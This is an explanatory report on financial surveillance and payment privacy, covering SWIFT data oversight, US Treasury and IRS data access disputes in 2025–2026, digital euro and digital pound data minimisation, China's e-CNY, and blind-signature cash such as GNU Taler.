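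A reporting threshold limits what the government collects, but inflation can weaken that limit without anyone deciding to, by bringing smaller transactions above the threshold. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880. GAO calculates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

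Congress has been considering a partial correction. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise the currency reporting threshold to $30,000, raise some thresholds for suspicious activity reports, and adjust them all for inflation every five years. A House committee has reported a similar bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025), to the full House.

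In March 2025, FinCEN lowered the threshold for reporting cash transactions to $200 for money transfer and currency exchange businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border in California and Texas (FinCEN, 2025). It said the reports would help investigators find drug cartels' money. After businesses sued, FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000, but in March 2026 it extended the order to parts of four states, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues new geographic targeting order for southwest border* (2026). The latest version, issued in September 2026, covers parts of eight counties in New Mexico and Texas.

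The businesses have had some success in court. The Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) describes a 2–1 federal appeals court ruling that upheld an order blocking enforcement in the California case. The court found that FinCEN had skipped the required public consultation and failed to consider the cost to businesses. It did not decide whether the reports were an unreasonable search, and it did not consider customers' rights. The ruling therefore restricts FinCEN's procedure more than its power, and a new order issued after proper consultation might survive. The government's appeal in the Texas case was still pending in September.

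In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve also dropped, without a court order, a plan to make banks keep identifying records for some cross-border transfers above $250, leaving the threshold at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*.

### Secret access to SWIFT

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks around the world. Its messages can contain the names and account numbers of the people sending and receiving money. Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began to obtain these messages in bulk for its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. It used administrative subpoenas, which it could issue without a judge's approval. It could subpoena the data because SWIFT kept a complete copy at a centre in Virginia.

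The programme had access controls from early on. The Treasury held the data on a separate system, and analysts had to record a link to a terrorism investigation before each search. SWIFT later placed representatives on site who could watch and stop searches, and an outside firm, Booz Allen Hamilton, audited the records. Officials said they had removed one person for an improper search.

Bank customers did not know about the programme until *The New York Times* and other newspapers revealed it in June 2006. The central banks that supervised SWIFT had known for years but considered it outside their responsibility. In September 2006, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken data protection law. US officials replied that the subpoenas were lawful and that the data had helped them catch dangerous people, including Hambali, a planner of the 2002 Bali bombings.

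At the end of 2009, SWIFT began to store messages between European banks only in Europe. The US Treasury could no longer subpoena a copy in Virginia, so it needed Europe's consent to get the data. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and approved a revised one in July, which took effect in August.

Under the 2010 agreement, the Treasury must tailor each request for data as narrowly as possible. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks the request before SWIFT hands over any data. Analysts may search the data for a person only when they already have evidence connecting that person to terrorism, and they may not use data mining or automated profiling. The Treasury must delete unextracted messages within five years. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can question or block individual searches.

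Europol's data protection inspectors tested the first of these safeguards in November 2010 and published their findings the following March. Europol had approved every request it had received, but the written requests were so general and so similar that the inspectors could not tell whether they met the agreement's conditions. American officials had given some Europol staff further reasons orally and told them not to take notes. The inspectors could confirm that Europol had checked the requests, but they could not repeat the check. Later inspections found better documentation, though much of the material remained secret.

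Europol was also an awkward choice of gatekeeper, because the agreement lets it ask the Treasury to search the data and it receives leads from the data. Refusing a request would have reduced a supply of intelligence that Europol wanted.

The overseers in Washington had a better view of the searches, and joint EU–US reviews have generally reported that the Treasury followed the rules. But overseers who check searches one by one can't establish whether the Treasury needed so many people's messages, and the volume is secret. They also could not rule out access by another route. In 2013, documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden led to reports that the US National Security Agency had targeted SWIFT separately. The European Parliament called for the EU to suspend the agreement, but the European Commission declined after American officials assured it that they had complied.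 When the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asked to read one of the inspectors' reports, the United States refused permission.

### The Treasury's payment systems in 2025

The controls on SWIFT data restrained analysts inside a programme that their superiors supported. Such controls face a harder test when senior officials want wider access and career staff object. This happened at the US Treasury in January 2025, when members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team President Trump had created to cut spending, sought access to the systems that make most federal payments. These systems handle tax refunds, pensions and salaries, and contain the bank details of millions of people. David Lebryk, the senior career official who had resisted the request, left the department.

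The best account of what followed comes from Treasury officials' sworn court statements. They had planned to give Marko Elez, a young engineer on the team, read-only access to certain systems on a government laptop with monitoring software. In early February they discovered that somebody had mistakenly given his account permission to change records in one payment system. They revoked the permission and found no sign that he had used it. After he resigned, a forensic review found that he had emailed a spreadsheet with names and payment amounts to two officials at another agency, without encrypting it or getting approval.

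The controls partly worked. Staff noticed the wrong permission quickly, and investigators could reconstruct what had happened from the records. But the read-only restriction depended on a setting that one person could get wrong, and the monitoring did not prevent the email.

Nineteen states sued, and a federal judge in New York blocked the DOGE team's access to Treasury data on 8 February. Another judge, Jeannette Vargas, extended the block two weeks later, finding that the Treasury had rushed the process without adequate vetting or training. She later let team members back in after the Treasury showed that it had trained and vetted them. In a separate case brought by unions and others, an appeals court in August overturned an order restricting DOGE's access at the Treasury and two other agencies. The litigation delayed access and improved the procedure for granting it, but did not establish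 that the president's team had no right to read the data.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

American law protects tax records more strictly than bank records. Congress tightened the rules in 1976, after President Nixon's White House had tried to use tax files against political enemies. The IRS must keep returns confidential unless a specific exception applies. One exception lets it share information with another agency investigating a crime unrelated to tax, but that agency must give the taxpayer's name and address and explain why it needs the information.

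In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use this exception to find people who might have stayed in the country illegally after being ordered to leave. The acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, decided to resign. In June, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS matched the list against its files by computer and in August gave ICE about 47,000 addresses. Many of these people had filed returns on the understanding that the IRS would not pass their details to immigration authorities.

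Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in Washington, halted the arrangement in November 2025, ruling that it probably broke the confidentiality law. In February 2026 the IRS admitted that it had disclosed some addresses even though ICE's requests lacked legally required information. Kollar-Kotelly then found that the agency had broken the law about 42,700 times. Two days before that finding, an appeals court hearing a different challenge had declined to block the sharing, because it read the law as allowing the IRS to disclose addresses. The law's protection therefore depended partly on which court heard the case.

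The address requirement is a small hurdle that makes sense when an investigator asks about one suspect, because a clerk could send back a request with the address missing. When a computer matched 1.28 million names in one batch, nobody examined each request, and the IRS repeated the same error tens of thousands of times. By the time a judge had counted the violations, ICE had held the addresses for six months. A judge in Massachusetts had ordered ICE not to use them, but such an order depends on the agency that already has the data to obey it.

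### New uses for payment records in India and Russia

Function creep is the use of data or a power for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Some scholars think surveillance powers tend to expand and rarely contract, but cases vary a good deal.

A mild example comes from India, where the government encouraged even street vendors to accept phone payments through UPI, the country's instant payment system. In July 2025 the tax department of the southern state of Karnataka used UPI records to send notices to about 6,000 small traders whose receipts seemed too high for a sales tax exemption. Some totals included family loans or sales of untaxed goods such as vegetables. Shops in Bengaluru put up signs refusing UPI and asking for cash, and within weeks the state's chief minister promised not to pursue old debts from traders who registered. Tax officials had legal authority to request the data,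 and some of the traders may well have owed tax. The traders were protected because they could switch to cash and because the government wanted their votes.

Donors to the Russian opposition had much less protection. In June 2021 a Moscow court banned the Anti-Corruption Foundation of Alexei Navalny, the leading opposition politician, as extremist. The foundation resumed collecting card donations that August through Stripe, a foreign payment company, and told supporters that this was safe. But the payments carried an identifier that Russian banks stored, and investigators used it to find donors. Courts have since convicted dozens of people of financing extremism, some for donating a few hundred roubles a month.

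Restricting the use of financial records to a stated purpose offers little protection when the government can redefine the purpose. Many countries let police search bank records for payments to extremists. Russia changed who counted as an extremist, and investigators then used this existing power against Navalny's supporters. The banks did not need to collect anything new, and the investigators did not need to break a rule about the purpose of the data.

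Democratic governments also redefine such categories, though in some cases with far better reasons. In February 2025 the United States designated eight criminal groups, including six Mexican drug cartels, as terrorist organisations, and FinCEN cites these designations to support its border reporting orders.

### Logs that the public can check

In most of these cases, outsiders learned about the access late, from a leak or a lawsuit. Cryptographers have proposed audit logs that would let the public check secret access continuously without learning whose records officials read.

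The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any document into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the text from the fingerprint. If each log entry includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, and an official deletes or edits an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match the log. Newspapers, courts or universities can keep copies of the latest fingerprint, and any of them can detect the change.

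To keep each entry secret, an agency publishes a commitment, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the document combined with a long random number. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing a name and testing whether it matches. The agency can't swap the document later, because a different one would not match the published fingerprint. An inspector or a court can demand the original and check it against the fingerprint.

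Suppose an agent wants to read the reports on the restaurant owner. A judge signs an order and publishes a commitment to it. The agent publishes a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the request falls within a judge's signed order and reveals nothing else. FinCEN's computer checks the proof before it releases the reports, then publishes a sealed entry of its own. The public sees that one search took place under a valid order, but not the owner's name or the suspected crime.

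Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues designed a system along these lines in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), for the secret court orders that American police use to obtain data from technology companies. The system also lets judges use a technique called secure multiparty computation to publish combined statistics, such as the total number of orders issued, without disclosing their own figures to one another or to the public.

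Such a log would have helped with some of the failures above. Europol's inspectors could have demanded a record of the reasons for each SWIFT request that nobody could alter later, although an official might still have written vague or dishonest reasons. If the log had publicly listed the number of people in each request, anyone could have seen in June 2025, before the IRS sent any addresses, that ICE had asked about 1.28 million taxpayers at once.

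An access log doesn't record uses of the data outside the system it monitors. The agencies that download FinCEN's data could search their copies without making an entry, and an official can photograph a screen. Designers also have to decide whether viewing search results counts as access, because users can often read what they need from the results page, as they already can in FinCEN's tool. A stronger design would keep the records encrypted and release the key only after the request had been logged, perhaps also requiring several keyholders to agree. But a government that runs the database can order its engineers to build a way around these controls, and the log would not show that entries were missing.

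A log also cannot prevent abuse that the law permits. In Russia, a log could have contained a valid authorisation for every search of the donors' accounts.

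## Data minimisation: separating identity from payments

Data minimisation means collecting, passing on and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. It leaves less for an authorised official to read. A court cannot make a central bank hand over names it never received, and a new government cannot get them from the bank by rewriting the access rules.

Data missing from one place may still be held in another. A central bank's ledger might show only that code 7731 paid 30 euros to code 4417, while the commercial bank that issued code 7731 has the payment details as well as the customer's name and address. Police who want the name will therefore ask the commercial bank. A claim that a digital currency minimises data means little unless it specifies which party will not have the data.

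Some facts about customers can stay private because nobody needs to record them. In July 2025, the European Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed that banks should not have to register whether a new digital euro customer is an asylum seeker. If banks never record this, a later government cannot search their records for it. Most payment data is harder to leave out, because somebody has to check that the payer has the money.

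### An online payment in digital euros

The planned digital euro has an offline version, which stores money on a device, and an online version, which runs through accounts. The European Parliament's *Report on the establishment of the digital euro* (2026), a draft law from its economic committee, lists the data that each party could process in an online payment.

Suppose the customer at the pharmacy opens a digital euro account. Her bank checks her identity, as anti-money-laundering rules require, and generates a "user identifier", a code that the European Central Bank (ECB) must not be able to trace to a person. The ECB also plans to limit how much each person can hold, and has analysed the effects of limits of up to €3,000. Her bank therefore has to find out whether she already has digital euros elsewhere. It can check a "single access point", a central index of user identifiers that the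 ECB may set up alone or with the national central banks, which together with the ECB form the Eurosystem.

When a customer pays 30 euros for medicine, her bank sees her name, the pharmacy and the amount. Before the payment settles, a fraud detection service estimates the risk that it is fraudulent. The ECB could run this service itself or appoint a contractor to do so. The service may receive the account identifier, the amount and the range that her phone's internet address falls in.

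The Eurosystem's settlement system then receives an alias for the customer, proof that she controls the money, and references to the holdings to debit and credit. Once it records the transfer, the payment is final. The pharmacy's bank sees the money arrive and must move it into an ordinary account within 24 hours, the longest that businesses could hold digital euros, according to the European Parliament's *Establishment of the digital euro* (2026).

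| Who | What they would probably hold | Could they name the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's bank | Her name, her account, the pharmacy, the amount | Yes |
| Pharmacy's bank | The pharmacy's name and account, the amount, a code for the customer | Not without help from her bank |
| Eurosystem settlement system | Alias, account numbers, amount, references to both holdings | Not without other data |
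| Eurosystem index of users | User identifier, account number, balance, holding limit | Not without other data |
| Fraud detection service | Account identifier, amount, range of internet addresses | Not without other data |

The draft would reduce the data shared in each payment by having banks check all their digital euro customers against the EU's financial sanctions lists at least once a day, and not again at each payment. When a customer pays a pharmacy 30 euros, the pharmacy's bank would therefore not need her name for sanctions screening.

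The digital euro rules limit a user's own bank much less than they first appear to. An annex lists the data that banks may process, but it covers only holding limits, moving money in and out of digital euros, and supplying offline devices. Other laws determine what the bank collects for fraud, money laundering and tax checks, the purposes for which a state is most likely to want the user's records.

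### Making and reversing a pseudonym

The simplest pseudonym is a random number. The bank writes the number next to the customer's name in a private table, and nobody can work out her name from the number alone. But if she opened accounts at two banks, each would give her a different random number, and the central index would not show that one person held both accounts. To enforce a limit per person, the banks need a way to recognise when they share a customer.

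The banks could all apply the same hash function to her national identity number. Each bank would then produce the same fingerprint, and the index would reveal the second account. But an outsider could compute the same fingerprints. If identity numbers have nine digits, there are only a billion of them, and a single modern graphics card can compute a billion fingerprints in about a second. The outsider would make a complete table of numbers and fingerprints, then look up her fingerprint to find her number.

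Banks can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each identity number before computing the fingerprint, so that nobody without the key can build the table. But whoever holds the key can convert any list of citizens into a list of codes. If every bank holds a copy, a leak at one bank exposes the customers of all of them. If a single agency holds it, a government only has to take over that agency. The draft law defines the user identifier by who must not be able to trace it, but does not specify how to create it.

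The easiest way to identify the person behind a pseudonym is to ask her bank, which must keep the link between code and name while she is a customer. EU anti-money-laundering rules generally require banks to keep customer records for five years after she leaves. The Eurosystem could also learn names if it obtained a bank's table of codes and names, legally or otherwise. The ECB already supervises the euro area's largest banks, and the draft leaves its supervisory powers intact. Parliament's version requires the ECB to separate supervision from its digital euro work, but this is soft privacy because it depends on the ECB following the rule.

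Her account number would also stay the same when she moved to another bank, so she would not have to tell her employer or landlord about the change. But the same number could then be attached to every online payment she makes for decades.

### What the two sides want from the law

The European Commission proposed the digital euro law in 2023. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then each prepared a position before negotiating the final text. *Das sind die strittigen Fragen beim Digitalen Euro* (Pitz, 2026) reported that data protection was still in dispute in Parliament at the end of April 2026. Parliament's economic committee adopted its text in June.

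The Commission's proposal required technical measures to ensure that the Eurosystem could not "directly" identify users. A ledger that uses codes instead of names easily meets that standard. The European Parliament's text removes "directly" from the main provisions, which may be its most important change on privacy, and adds that the Eurosystem must not be able to link users to specific transactions. Read strictly, the new wording would also rule out a ledger from which the ECB could identify someone by combining clues. However, the drafters left "directly" in one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, so a court might have to decide which standard they meant.

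Parliament's text mentions zero-knowledge proofs only in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create duties by itself. The corresponding article calls for "state-of-the-art technologies" that ensure privacy by design, without naming any, so the ECB could probably build the system without zero-knowledge proofs.

The text is also inconsistent about the app the ECB would offer to users. One article bars the ECB from accessing any personal data in relation to the app, but an annex lists the personal data the ECB may process to let people use it, including the user identifier and account number.

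The Commission would also be able to update the lists of data without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objected within three months. It would have to keep the Eurosystem's list complete and closed, so it couldn't add a vague catch-all category, but it could add specific new ones. This procedure makes sense when engineers discover that they need an extra technical field, but it could also expand what a central ledger records about everybody, with less public attention than a new law would draw.

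In a joint opinion in October 2023, the EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, questioned whether the central index of users was necessary and noted that decentralised storage was technically possible. They thought the rules on the fraud detection service were too vague for people to foresee how the service would use their data. They also recommended a privacy threshold, below which nobody would trace online payments for anti-money-laundering purposes.

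Parliament accepted parts of this advice. It kept the index in its text but asked the Eurosystem to consider decentralised storage "where appropriate". The text also requires consultation with the Supervisor before the ECB works out the details of the fraud service. Instead of a privacy threshold, Parliament asked the Commission to report, within three years of the first issuance, on special rules for small online payments. If the digital euro launches in 2029, that report could arrive as late as 2032, and any change would then need another law.

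The Council of the EU's mandate, *Single currency Package* (2025), is dated 17 December 2025. Governments agreed on it two days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Governments Agree on Digital Euro in Key Step for Project* (2025). A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU agrees position on the digital euro* (2025), describes online and offline payments with "a high degree of privacy", a phrase that could cover anything from a ledger of codes to hidden balances. The Council started from the same basic structure as Parliament, with separate lists of data for banks, the Eurosystem and support services. In the Council's *Presidency discussion note on privacy (WK 3948/25) MS comments*, one delegation asked whether these lists were still correct or needed an update.

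Privacy does not seem to be delaying the digital euro law. Negotiators ended more than 14 hours of talks without a deal on 19 November 2026, according to Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026). They disagreed about payment services for people under sanctions that the EU does not recognise, such as the International Criminal Court judges sanctioned by the United States. They also discussed merchants' fees, and planned to meet again. The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) reported that the legislation was still a draft in early December, but that the ECB was going ahead with plans for a pilot in the second half of 2027.

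### The ECB and its critics in Dresden

The ECB says it will use pseudonymisation, hashing and encryption so that it cannot directly link payments to particular people. In the summary of its *Progress on the preparation phase of a digital euro*, published in October 2025, it promises "a cash-like level of privacy" for offline payments but not for online ones.

Mikolai Gütschow and Özgür Kesim, who research payment systems, think the online version of the digital euro would not improve on today's bank accounts at all. In TU Dresden's *EU Decision on the Digital Euro* (2026), Kesim points out that the privacy promises restrict what the ECB can see, while payment providers could monitor all online payments and would be legally required to do so. Gütschow adds that merging the central database with other data later would not be technically difficult. He would prefer not to centralise payment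 data, even under pseudonyms.

Both researchers work on GNU Taler, a rival payment system that hides the buyer's identity, so they have a stake in the argument. "No improvement" is also a slight overstatement. A card network would no longer see the purchase, and Parliament's text would stop banks from reusing data from basic digital euro services for other purposes. These changes matter to someone who dislikes targeted advertising, but they don't help a customer worried about her own government. Her bank would know as much as before, and the Eurosystem would have a new central record of her payments under a code.

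An ECB official dismissed privacy fears at a conference in Lisbon in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026). Gütschow's objection concerns what somebody could do with the database later, perhaps after the current central bankers have left. The obvious defence of the design, that the ECB has no names and no interest in collecting them, doesn't address this objection, though it is a good answer to people who worry that central bankers will look through their purchases.

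### The digital pound and hidden balances

The Bank of England and the British government have described their proposed digital pound as "private but not anonymous". Private firms would identify customers and provide wallets, and the Bank would run a central ledger without receiving personal data. In January 2024, after a consultation that drew more than 50,000 responses, the government promised to pass a law guaranteeing users' privacy before any launch. Police could still get records from the wallet firms under the same kinds of legal powers they use for bank accounts. Like the online digital euro, the digital pound would mainly keep names from the central bank.

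With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Bank has explored whether cryptography could remove more data from the central ledger. They looked at pseudonymisation, which hides names, and at zero-knowledge proofs and joint computation, which can also hide amounts and balances.

Suppose the ledger stores only a commitment to the customer's balance, sealed like the entries in the audit log described earlier. Write C(100) for a commitment to £100. Some commitments have a useful property: if the random numbers inside them match up, anyone can combine two of them and check that the hidden amounts add up to a third. To pay £30, the customer replaces C(100) with C(70) for herself and C(30) for the pharmacy. The central bank checks that

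C(70) × C(30) = C(100)

and knows that the payment created no new money, although it has not seen any of the three amounts.

This check alone would let a dishonest customer split C(100) into C(−900) for herself and C(1,000) for a friend, because these also add up to 100. Customers therefore have to attach a zero-knowledge proof that neither new amount is negative. The proof does not hide which accounts are involved, so the central bank can still see that a customer pays the same clinic every month unless the system hides the accounts too.

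If the customer's phone makes the proof, her wallet firm may not need to know the amounts either. But if the firm makes the proof for her, it has to know them, so she gains privacy only from the central bank.

Secure multiparty computation could enforce a holding limit across several wallet firms. Suppose the limit is £10,000 and a customer holds £6,000 with one firm and £7,000 with another. Neither firm wants to tell the other her balance. Each firm splits the balance it holds into two random-looking pieces and sends one piece to each of two servers.

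| | Sent to server A | Sent to server B | Hidden balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wallet firm | 41,250 | −35,250 | 6,000 |
| Second wallet firm | −12,400 | 19,400 | 7,000 |
| Sum | 28,850 | −15,850 | 13,000 |

Neither server can recover a balance from its own pieces, but their two sums add up to £13,000, which is over the limit. Real systems do the arithmetic so that each piece is statistically useless by itself, and they can reveal only whether the total is over the limit.

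The protection disappears if the two servers pool their pieces. Competing companies that would both lose customers over a scandal are unlikely to do this, but it becomes much more likely if both are in the same country and receive the same secret order. The MIT work was research into what is possible, and designs that hide more need more computing and testing before millions of people can depend on them.

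### Managed anonymity in China

China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, uses the phrase "managed anonymity" for its digital currency, the e-CNY. In a July 2021 white paper, it explained the principle as anonymity for small payments and traceability for large ones. A person can open the most basic wallet with only a phone number, but its limits are low, reportedly 2,000 yuan per payment and 5,000 yuan per day. Higher limits require an identity document and a bank account, and a wallet without limits requires a visit to a bank.

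The basic wallet gives customers privacy from some parties. A shop does not need to learn a customer's name, and an online shopping platform can receive payment without getting her bank details. Chinese users might well value this because the big private payment apps collect a great deal of data about them.

An anonymous e-CNY wallet's privacy from the state depends on the phone company. Chinese phone companies must check a customer's identity before selling a SIM card, so the phone number on the wallet can be traced to a name. Mu Changchun, who then led the central bank's digital currency research, said in 2021 that the law bars phone companies from disclosing that name to third parties, including the central bank. The white paper describes an internal firewall around e-CNY data, special staff to manage the data, and audits. It says the central bank will not give the data to other government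 agencies unless laws or regulations provide otherwise.

The central bank has not published enough technical detail for outsiders to tell which records the central ledger keeps, how the system generates its codes, or what happens when the police ask for a name.

The e-CNY's basic wallet is broadly similar to the online digital euro. In both, a central bank sees codes that another company can link to people. The e-CNY wallet requires less information from the customer, because the wallet provider need not see an identity document. Europeans are still better protected, since they have courts that rule against governments, independent data protection authorities and a draft law that anyone can read. But those protections come from institutions, so another country would need more than the design to reproduce them. Keeping names from the central bank divides information between parts of a system,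 and a government that can command all of the parts can put it back together.

### Catching criminals without names

In Project Hertha's simulation, the payment system's model found 39% of illicit accounts without using any names. This is some evidence against the usual objection to minimisation, which is that police and banks need full records to detect crime.

The payment system could do this because it has data on transactions across banks. Suppose a launderer sends money from an account at one bank through accounts at two others and back to where it started. Each bank's records show only ordinary-looking transfers in and out, but the payment system's records show the whole loop. Its risk scores helped banks most when the crimes followed patterns that were new to the models. In those cases, banks found 26% more illicit accounts with the scores than without them.

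The overall gain was smaller, and the banks did better than the payment system by itself, so Hertha doesn't show that names are unnecessary. It does suggest that a central system can help banks without learning who their customers are, provided someone can identify the few accounts that deserve investigation. Anyone proposing that a central bank should receive names to fight money laundering would have to explain why scores on pseudonymous accounts are not enough.

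The digital euro's fraud detection service would be a real system of roughly this kind. Under Parliament's list, the service could receive account identifiers and amounts, as Hertha's model did, and also the range of internet addresses, which can give a rough location. Parliament would allow automated measures in the service only for preventing fraud. But the same data could be used just as well to search for political associates, so the restriction depends on the people who control the service.

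### Whether pseudonymous records stay minimal

EU law treats identifiability as relative too. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute about comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, which an EU agency had passed to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the people. Under EU data protection law, that assessment takes account of the cost and time identification would require and the technology available.

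Language models have already made it much cheaper to identify people, so a central ledger that is safely pseudonymous when the digital euro launches might not stay that way, even if its records don't change.

An attacker with access to such a ledger could start by working out which code belongs to each shop. They could buy a coffee at a café and look for a payment of that amount at that moment, and the receiving code must be the café's. Making one small purchase at each of 10,000 shops would cost perhaps €20,000 and take a lot of time, but it would be unnecessary wherever a business's code was already known. The ledger would then show which code paid at which shop and when. This is close to the data in the study by de Montjoye and colleagues, in which four purchases were enough to single out 90% of 1.1 million people. The euro area has about 350 million people, so an attacker would probably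 need a few more facts about each person, but the ledger's exact times and amounts also make each fact more revealing. A language model could collect those facts from what people post online.

The attacker would not have to crack any encryption or obtain a bank's table of names. Parliament's stricter wording seems to forbid the Eurosystem from keeping a ledger that makes such an attack possible, but a ban on the ability to identify people is hard to enforce because that ability depends on what other data and software exist. Parliament's text also requires regular updates to the privacy measures. These updates protect new payments better than old ones, because a stronger pseudonym introduced in 2035 would not protect a copy of the ledger made in 2032.

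Designers could give the customer a new alias for every payment, though the system would also have to hide that all the aliases draw on the same balance. They could hide amounts, as in the commitment scheme above, which would make the coffee purchase harder to find but leave its time visible. They could also delete the link between payer and payee soon after settlement and keep only balances. Deletion is the simplest option and protects against software that has not been invented yet, but it makes it harder to investigate fraud that customers report months later. Parliament's article on the fraud service requires "appropriate storage limitation" but does not specify a number of days.

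The 2027 pilot would be a good opportunity to measure the risk. It will involve 36 payment providers, and the users will be staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks. Some staff could volunteer their pilot records, with the names removed, to an outside team with a current AI model.

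## Anonymous payments: blind signatures and offline devices

A ledger of codes still shows which payments came from the same account, and an attacker can use that pattern to find the account's owner. Anonymous payment systems try to avoid creating this pattern. Some use blind signatures, which let a bank issue a digital coin that it cannot recognise when someone spends it. Others keep money on tamper-resistant chips and pass it directly from one device to another.

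The American cryptographer David Chaum invented blind signatures in the early 1980s. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983), he warned that the structure of electronic payments could affect both personal privacy and criminals' use of money, and argued that a new system should ideally address both.

### How a bank signs a coin it cannot see

BIS's *Project Tourbillon* (2023) compares a blind signature to an old kind of notary's stamp, which embosses a document through a sealed envelope. A customer writes a serial number on paper, seals it in an envelope and pays the notary to emboss it. She then throws away the envelope and keeps a stamped document with a number that nobody else has seen.

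The digital version replaces the envelope with multiplication. Suppose the bank uses RSA, a common signature scheme, with numbers far too small for real use. It publishes the number 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. After each calculation, everyone divides by 33 and keeps only the remainder. The two exponents undo each other, so cubing a number and then raising the result to the seventh power gives the original number.

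1. The customer's phone picks a coin, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2.
2. It multiplies the coin by the cube of the factor. 5 × 2³ is 40, which leaves 7, and the phone sends 7 to the bank.
3. The bank takes the money from her account and signs 7 by raising it to the seventh power. 7⁷ is 823,543, which leaves 28, and the bank sends back 28.
4. The phone divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14, the bank's signature on coin 5.
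5. She pays the pharmacy with the coin and its signature. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, since 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5.

This works because signing 5 × 2³ gives 5⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves the same remainder as 2. Dividing by 2 therefore leaves 5⁷, the signature the bank would have made if it had seen the coin. *Novel Blockchain-based Protocols for Electronic Voting and Auctions* (2025) uses the same steps to separate voters from their votes.

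When the pharmacy deposits the coin, the bank sees 5 and 14 for the first time. It can't tell from these numbers which customer's request produced them, because other coins would have produced the same request.

| Coin | Blinding factor | Bank receives | Bank returns | Signature after unblinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 28 | 14 |
| 2 | 26 | 7 | 28 | 29 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 28 | 16 |

Each of the 20 numbers below 33 that share no divisor with it other than 1 can serve as a coin, and each has exactly one factor that turns it into 7. The bank could list all 20 pairs of coin and factor but would have no reason to prefer one, because the phone chose the factor at random. Chaum (1984), in *Blind Signature System*, proved this property without assuming that any calculation is too hard to perform. Even if the bank and the shop pool all their information from the protocol, it tells them nothing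 about who paid. Ordinary encryption is weaker in this respect, since a government can store an encrypted message and hope to break it decades later.

Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can see that 33 is 3 × 11 and work out the secret exponent. They also have to prevent a simple forgery. A customer with signed coins 5 and 4 could multiply the coins to get 20 and their signatures to get 26, which is a valid signature on a coin the bank never issued. *Offline Digital Euro* (2024), a design for a central bank currency, prevents this by having the bank sign a hash of the serial number, like the fingerprints used in the audit logs described earlier. The forger would then need to find a serial number with the right fingerprint, which is practically impossible.

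The bank also cannot see the value of a coin it is signing, so it uses a separate key for each denomination. Anything it signs with its 10-euro key is worth 10 euros.

A government that controls the software could still trace payments. If an official app always chose 2 as the blinding factor, the bank could undo the blinding and recognise every coin, while payments would look normal to customers. The bank could also give a targeted customer's phone a special key, so that it could recognise her coins when shops deposited them. Open-source wallets and a public list of the bank's keys make both methods easier to detect.

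### Spending the same coin twice

A digital coin is only a number, so its owner can copy it. To stop a coin from being spent twice, the bank in an online system keeps a list of spent coins. When the pharmacy submits a coin, the bank checks the signature and looks for the serial number on the list. If the number is new, the bank adds it and credits the pharmacy. It refuses any later copy, and it does not need to know who withdrew the coin.

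This check requires a connection to the bank. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) proposed the first untraceable cash that works offline, in which spending a coin twice exposes the customer. Roughly, each coin contains the customer's account number, split many times into two random-looking pieces. The shop's terminal randomly picks one piece of each pair to see, and one piece of a pair reveals nothing on its own. If the customer spends the coin again elsewhere, the second terminal will almost certainly pick the other piece of at least one pair, and the bank can combine the two pieces to get her account number. With 20 pairs, her chance of not being identified is about one in a million.

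The bank discovers the fraud only after both shops have handed over their goods, however, and the thief may have used somebody else's phone.

### Why GNU Taler hides the payer and exposes the payee

Banks tried Chaum's electronic cash in the 1990s, but customers mostly chose credit cards for online shopping, and Chaum's company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in 1998. GNU Taler, a free-software payment system, is a modern system based on his work. In *How to issue a central bank digital currency* (2021), Chaum, Grothoff and Moser proposed a similar design for central banks. They argue that an account always comes with a history of its transactions, while a coin needs to carry only its value and its issuer's signature. They conclude that only coins can reproduce the privacy of cash, and the first reason they give for wanting that privacy is protection from government surveillance.

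To use Taler, a customer sends money from her bank account to the operator, and her phone withdraws blindly signed coins. When she pays the pharmacy, it has to deposit the coins immediately, since it cannot otherwise know whether she has already spent a copy. The operator then transfers the money to the pharmacy's bank account, where a tax inspector can find it. A pharmacist cannot hide the sale simply by keeping the coins and spending them later.

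Taler's developers want this result. *Unchained Digital Cash Payments* (Grothoff, Rappaport and Benoist, 2025) lists among Taler's design goals that it must protect buyers' privacy and must let the state tax income and act against illegal business. Chaum described a protocol for anonymous payees in 1984, so the choice is not mathematically necessary.

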